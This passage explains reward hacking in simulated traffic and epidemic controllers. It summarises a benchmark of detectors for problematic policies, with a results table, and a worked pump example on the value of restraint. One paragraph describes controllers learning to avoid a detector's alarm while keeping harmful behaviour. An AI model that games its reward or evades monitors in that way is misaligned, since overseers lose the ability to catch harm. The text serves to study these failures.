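An engineer can inspect the policy before deployment instead of waiting for a plant reading to cross a threshold. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this, Polynomaly, from their traffic and epidemic simulators. A detector receives a trusted policy with acceptable but not optimal results and must decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic.

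They tested three simple detectors. Each measures how differently the two policies choose actions at every step, using one of two standard distances between probability distributions (Jensen–Shannon or Hellinger), then takes either the mean or the range of these distances. The table shows the chance that each detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

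| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge, misweighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Motorway merge, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Motorway merge, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Motorway bottleneck, misweighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
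| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The two detectors based on averages were barely better than guessing in the case where cars stopped on the ramp, although a person watching the simulation would notice the problem immediately. These detectors compare actions rather than their consequences, the same weakness Laidlaw and colleagues found in penalties on actions.

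Even the high percentages come from very few policies. The motorway bottleneck had only three acceptable ones, so the detector that scored 88.9% ranked 24 of 27 pairs correctly. Pan and colleagues also report an F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies detected. On the first task, none of the three detectors scored above 0.824, which is the score for calling every policy problematic.

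If a controller loses reward whenever a detector raises an alarm during training, it may learn to avoid the alarm without giving up the harmful behaviour. Pan and colleagues therefore warn that such detectors must withstand a policy that optimises against them. Using the detector only for a final check prevents the controller from training against it directly, but an engineer who retrains until a policy passes still selects for policies that the detector misses.

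### Gains given up and harm avoided

In the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, restraint usually prevented a larger loss than it caused. In the traffic task, training with a penalty on unfamiliar states and actions scored 220 points lower than training on the intended reward, but avoided a loss of 55,100 points relative to the base policy. In the epidemic task, it scored 8.5 points lower and avoided a loss of 17.3. But these simulators came from a study of reward hacking, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept tasks where unrestrained optimisation did serious harm. If an objective is already sound, restraint still lowers performance in the same way and may prevent no harm.

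For the two pumps, we can calculate how much restraint is worthwhile. Suppose the engineer thinks pump A's unknown limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100, and each cubic metre above it causes $k$ dollars of damage an hour. Moving the flow up by $d$ saves $d$ dollars and causes an average of $kd^2/100$ dollars of damage, so the expected net saving is

$$d - \frac{k d^2}{100},$$

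which is highest at $d = 50/k$. A maximum move of 20 is right if the damage is 2.50 dollars per cubic metre, and a move of 10 is right if it is 5 dollars. If the damage is 1 dollar or less, the best choice is no restraint at all.

The engineer has to guess $k$ without knowing what the harm is, but the cost of replacing the equipment gives a rough idea of how bad it could be. The engineer can justify a larger first step with a pump that costs 20,000 dollars to replace than with a tokamak. If a mechanic inspects the pump at a flow of 55 and finds nothing wrong, the engineer can raise the flow again with less risk than in a single jump to 70.
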